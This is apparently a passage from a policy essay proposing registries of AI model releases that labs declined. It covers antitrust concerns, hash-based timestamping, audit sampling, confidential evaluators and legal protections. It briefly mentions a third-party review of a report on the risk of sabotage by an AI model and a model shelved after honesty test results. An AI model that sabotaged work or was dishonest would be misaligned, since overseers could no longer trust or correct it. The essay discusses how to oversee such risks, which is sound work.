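### When rivals agree not to release

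If five labs compared test results and agreed not to sell a certain kind of model for a year, customers would see the main suppliers jointly withholding a product, even if safety were the labs' only motive. Competition authorities are very suspicious of agreements to limit supply, partly because the companies save money by not racing each other. Governments that consult each other about refused nuclear exports don't have this problem because they aren't the sellers.

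A registry doesn't require any such agreement, because each lab can make its own decision and record it. Exchanging the information could still cause trouble. An entry opened before the decision would normally include a planned launch date, and rivals who could read each other's launch plans might coordinate without agreeing to, so labs should not see each other's open entries. Publishing old entries to everyone looks safer than circulating them privately. A government could remove more of the doubt by approving a particular exchange in advance or by setting the release standard itself.

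### Late, vague and missing entries

A lab can prove when it wrote an entry without showing the entry to anyone. It runs the text through a hash function, a formula that turns a document into a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to a third party that day. Changing one word would change the fingerprint, so anyone who reads the entry years later can check that nobody has rewritten it. The third party can also count the fingerprints and ask what became of each entry.

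This doesn't reveal options that the lab never entered. For those, an auditor needs other records. Suppose a lab considered 40 options in a year and left 3 of them out of the registry. An auditor picks 10 of the 40 at random from chip schedules and launch calendars, and looks for their entries. The chance of finding at least one gap is

$$1 - \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{40 \times 39 \times 38} \approx 59\%$$

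With 20 checks, it would be 88%.

Vague entries are harder to prevent. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document the law covers to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. A registry could adopt that rule and also require numbers where they exist. An entry of "worse at honesty" would then have to include a score, even if only the evaluator could read it.

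### Designs that limit the costs

| Design | Costs it reduces | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals only | Trade secrets | A lab can avoid an entry by giving another reason |
| Delayed publication | Trade secrets, dangerous details, competition problems | Warnings arrive late |
| Confidential third party | Trade secrets, dangerous details, competition problems | The public has to trust its judgement |
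| Published totals | Nearly all of them | Readers learn little about any one decision |
| Legal protection for candid entries | Lawsuits | It could deprive victims of evidence |

Recording only safety refusals is the weakest of these. The developer of lorcainide dropped the drug for commercial reasons, so a registry of safety refusals would have missed the deaths in its trial. The lab would also decide which of its refusals counted as safety refusals, and without a record of the options it approved, nobody could compare them with the ones it refused.

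Delaying disclosure does less harm with research results than with safety warnings. Suppose four rivals would each spend $3 million repeating a failed experiment, at times spread evenly over the next two years. Publishing immediately would save them $12 million, and publishing after a year would still save about $6 million. A year's delay could make a safety warning useless, because a single lab could release the same dangerous kind of model in the meantime. A sensible rule would require labs to send safety findings to an evaluator within days and let them hold back ordinary failed experiments for a year or two.

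Showing the registry to a third party in confidence is the design with the most practical experience behind it. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what the public version left out (METR, 2026). METR (2026) lists six levels of secrecy in describing how it protects confidential information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. For a registry, the third party should also have the right to publish the number of entries and how many of them the lab had withheld. An evaluator like METR relies on labs for access, and a lab could stop cooperating after a critical report. A regulator with legal powers could require access, but would need staff who understood the entries.

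Published totals would at least let outsiders calculate the range of possible harm rates. From 2027 California will publish anonymous yearly totals of critical safety incidents, and it could do the same for declined releases. However, the numbers are small enough to identify individual models. If a lab shelves one model in a year, a total of one release declined for "honesty" reveals which model it was. Combining the figures for all labs would prevent this, but readers could no longer tell which labs often decline releases and which almost never do.

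Legal protection would have to come from legislators, since a lab can't exempt itself from a subpoena. A partial model is the US law on plane crashes, which bars lawyers in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions but lets them use its factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect forecasts and dissenting opinions while leaving test results and dates open to the courts. If the rule protected facts too, a lab could shield damaging ones by copying them into the registry. Even the narrower rule would deprive people harmed by a model of some evidence that managers had ignored a warning, which may not be justified if the protection only slightly improves what assessors write.

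OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and published that model's results on many alignment tests, so disclosing the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests would probably give rivals little they could use. An evaluator could read the internal incident reports in confidence and publish a conclusion. The assessors' doubts would be the hardest part for OpenAI to disclose while it is defending itself against California's lawsuit.
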